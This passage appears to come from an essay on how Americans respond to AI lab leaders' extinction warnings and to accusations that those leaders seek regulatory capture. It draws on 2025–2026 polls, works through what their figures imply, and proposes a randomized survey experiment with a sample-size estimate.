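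Pollsters have asked much more about trust than about motives. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, asks about "the leaders of major AI companies". Someone might rate them as untrustworthy because of lost jobs, stolen books or a belief that they hide how dangerous their products are. Only people who think the leaders exaggerate the danger are giving the answer Andreessen would expect. In a survey of 2,064 adults in May, CBS News (2026) came closer by asking why companies encourage people to use AI, but that question doesn't cover their motives for warning about it. A useful question would ask whether lab leaders warn of extinction mainly because they believe the warnings, want favourable laws or want publicity, and would let people choose more than one.

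### Distrusting the labs and wanting rules

Most Americans distrust the lab leaders but still want to regulate their companies. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026), 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

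If 74% distrust the leaders and 86% want the standards, then at least 60% do both. Similarly, at least 47% distrust the leaders and are also concerned about human survival, so for roughly half the country or more, distrust of the people giving the warning has not removed the concern.

Quinnipiac's published summary doesn't divide these answers by party, but just 9% of all adults opposed the standards. Even if Republicans were only a quarter of the sample and every opponent was a Republican, 36% of Republicans would have opposed them. The true figure is probably lower, since some Democrats and independents must have opposed them too.

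Support for regulation also predates the most prominent accusations against Anthropic. In April 2025, six months before Sacks's post, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, by 69% to 15%. The charge has not turned the public against regulation, though support might have been higher without it.

The labs' own support for slowing down has not made the idea unpopular. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 69% had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Of all respondents, 55% thought a slowdown was a good thing, 13% thought it was a bad thing, and the rest gave no clear answer. If many people had concluded that anything Amodei wants must be a trick,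 one would expect more than 13% to object.

Distrust may even increase support for rules. In the same poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A voter who hears the charge might side with Hawley, who wants more supervision, or with Sacks, who wants less. The polls can't show which reaction the charge produces, because they measured trust and support at the same time and nobody assigned people at random to hear it. Someone who already dislikes regulation may also adopt the charge as a reason for opposing it, and come to distrust the companies as a result.

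Comparing surveys over time would help a little. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The survey ended on 5 October 2025, nine days before Sacks's post, so the institute could ask a new sample the same questions and look for changes by party. But so much else has happened since, including the attack on Hugging Face, that no one could confidently attribute such changes to the charge.

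### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In a 2025 article, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with a total of about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract the public from present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether it matters who gives the warning, or what happens when someone accuses that person of seeking a cartel.

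To test the charge, researchers could give everyone except a control group the same short warning that people may lose control of AI, and vary three things at random:

- The speaker could be the head of a lab, a university scientist with no shares in AI companies, or a former employee who gave up equity to speak.
- Some participants would then read an accusation of regulatory capture, from either an unnamed commentator or Trump, and the rest would read nothing further. Alexander gives a one-sentence summary of the charge that would be short enough to use.
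- The warning could come with no remedy, with federal approval of new models, or with a right to sue developers.

The three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | What should weaken belief in the danger | When the effect should mostly disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Source discounting | The accusation, if the head of a lab gave the warning | If the scientist gave it |
| Solution aversion | Federal approval as the remedy, among people who dislike regulation | If the remedy is a right to sue |
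| Party cues | The accusation from Trump, among Republicans | If the commentator makes the same accusation |

The control group, which reads no warning, is essential. If people who read both the warning and the accusation are still more worried than the control group, the accusation has only reduced the warning's effect. If they are less worried than the control group, the accusation has made them doubt a danger they already believed in, and discounting the warning can't explain that.

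Researchers should ask participants separately whether the danger is real, whether the speaker is honest and whether the government should act. A participant may think Amodei is a fraud and still want federal testing, and without separate questions researchers could wrongly conclude that the accusation had changed that person's mind about the danger. They should also question everyone again a month later, in case the warning still influences participants after their suspicion of the speaker fades, as it did with Pravda's readers.

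Such a study would have to be large. Suppose about half of participants believe in the danger to begin with, and the accusation lowers that share by five percentage points when a lab chief gives the warning and not at all when a scientist does. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or about 12,500 in all. To detect the same difference among Republicans, they would need 12,500 Republicans. A ten-point difference would require a quarter as many people.
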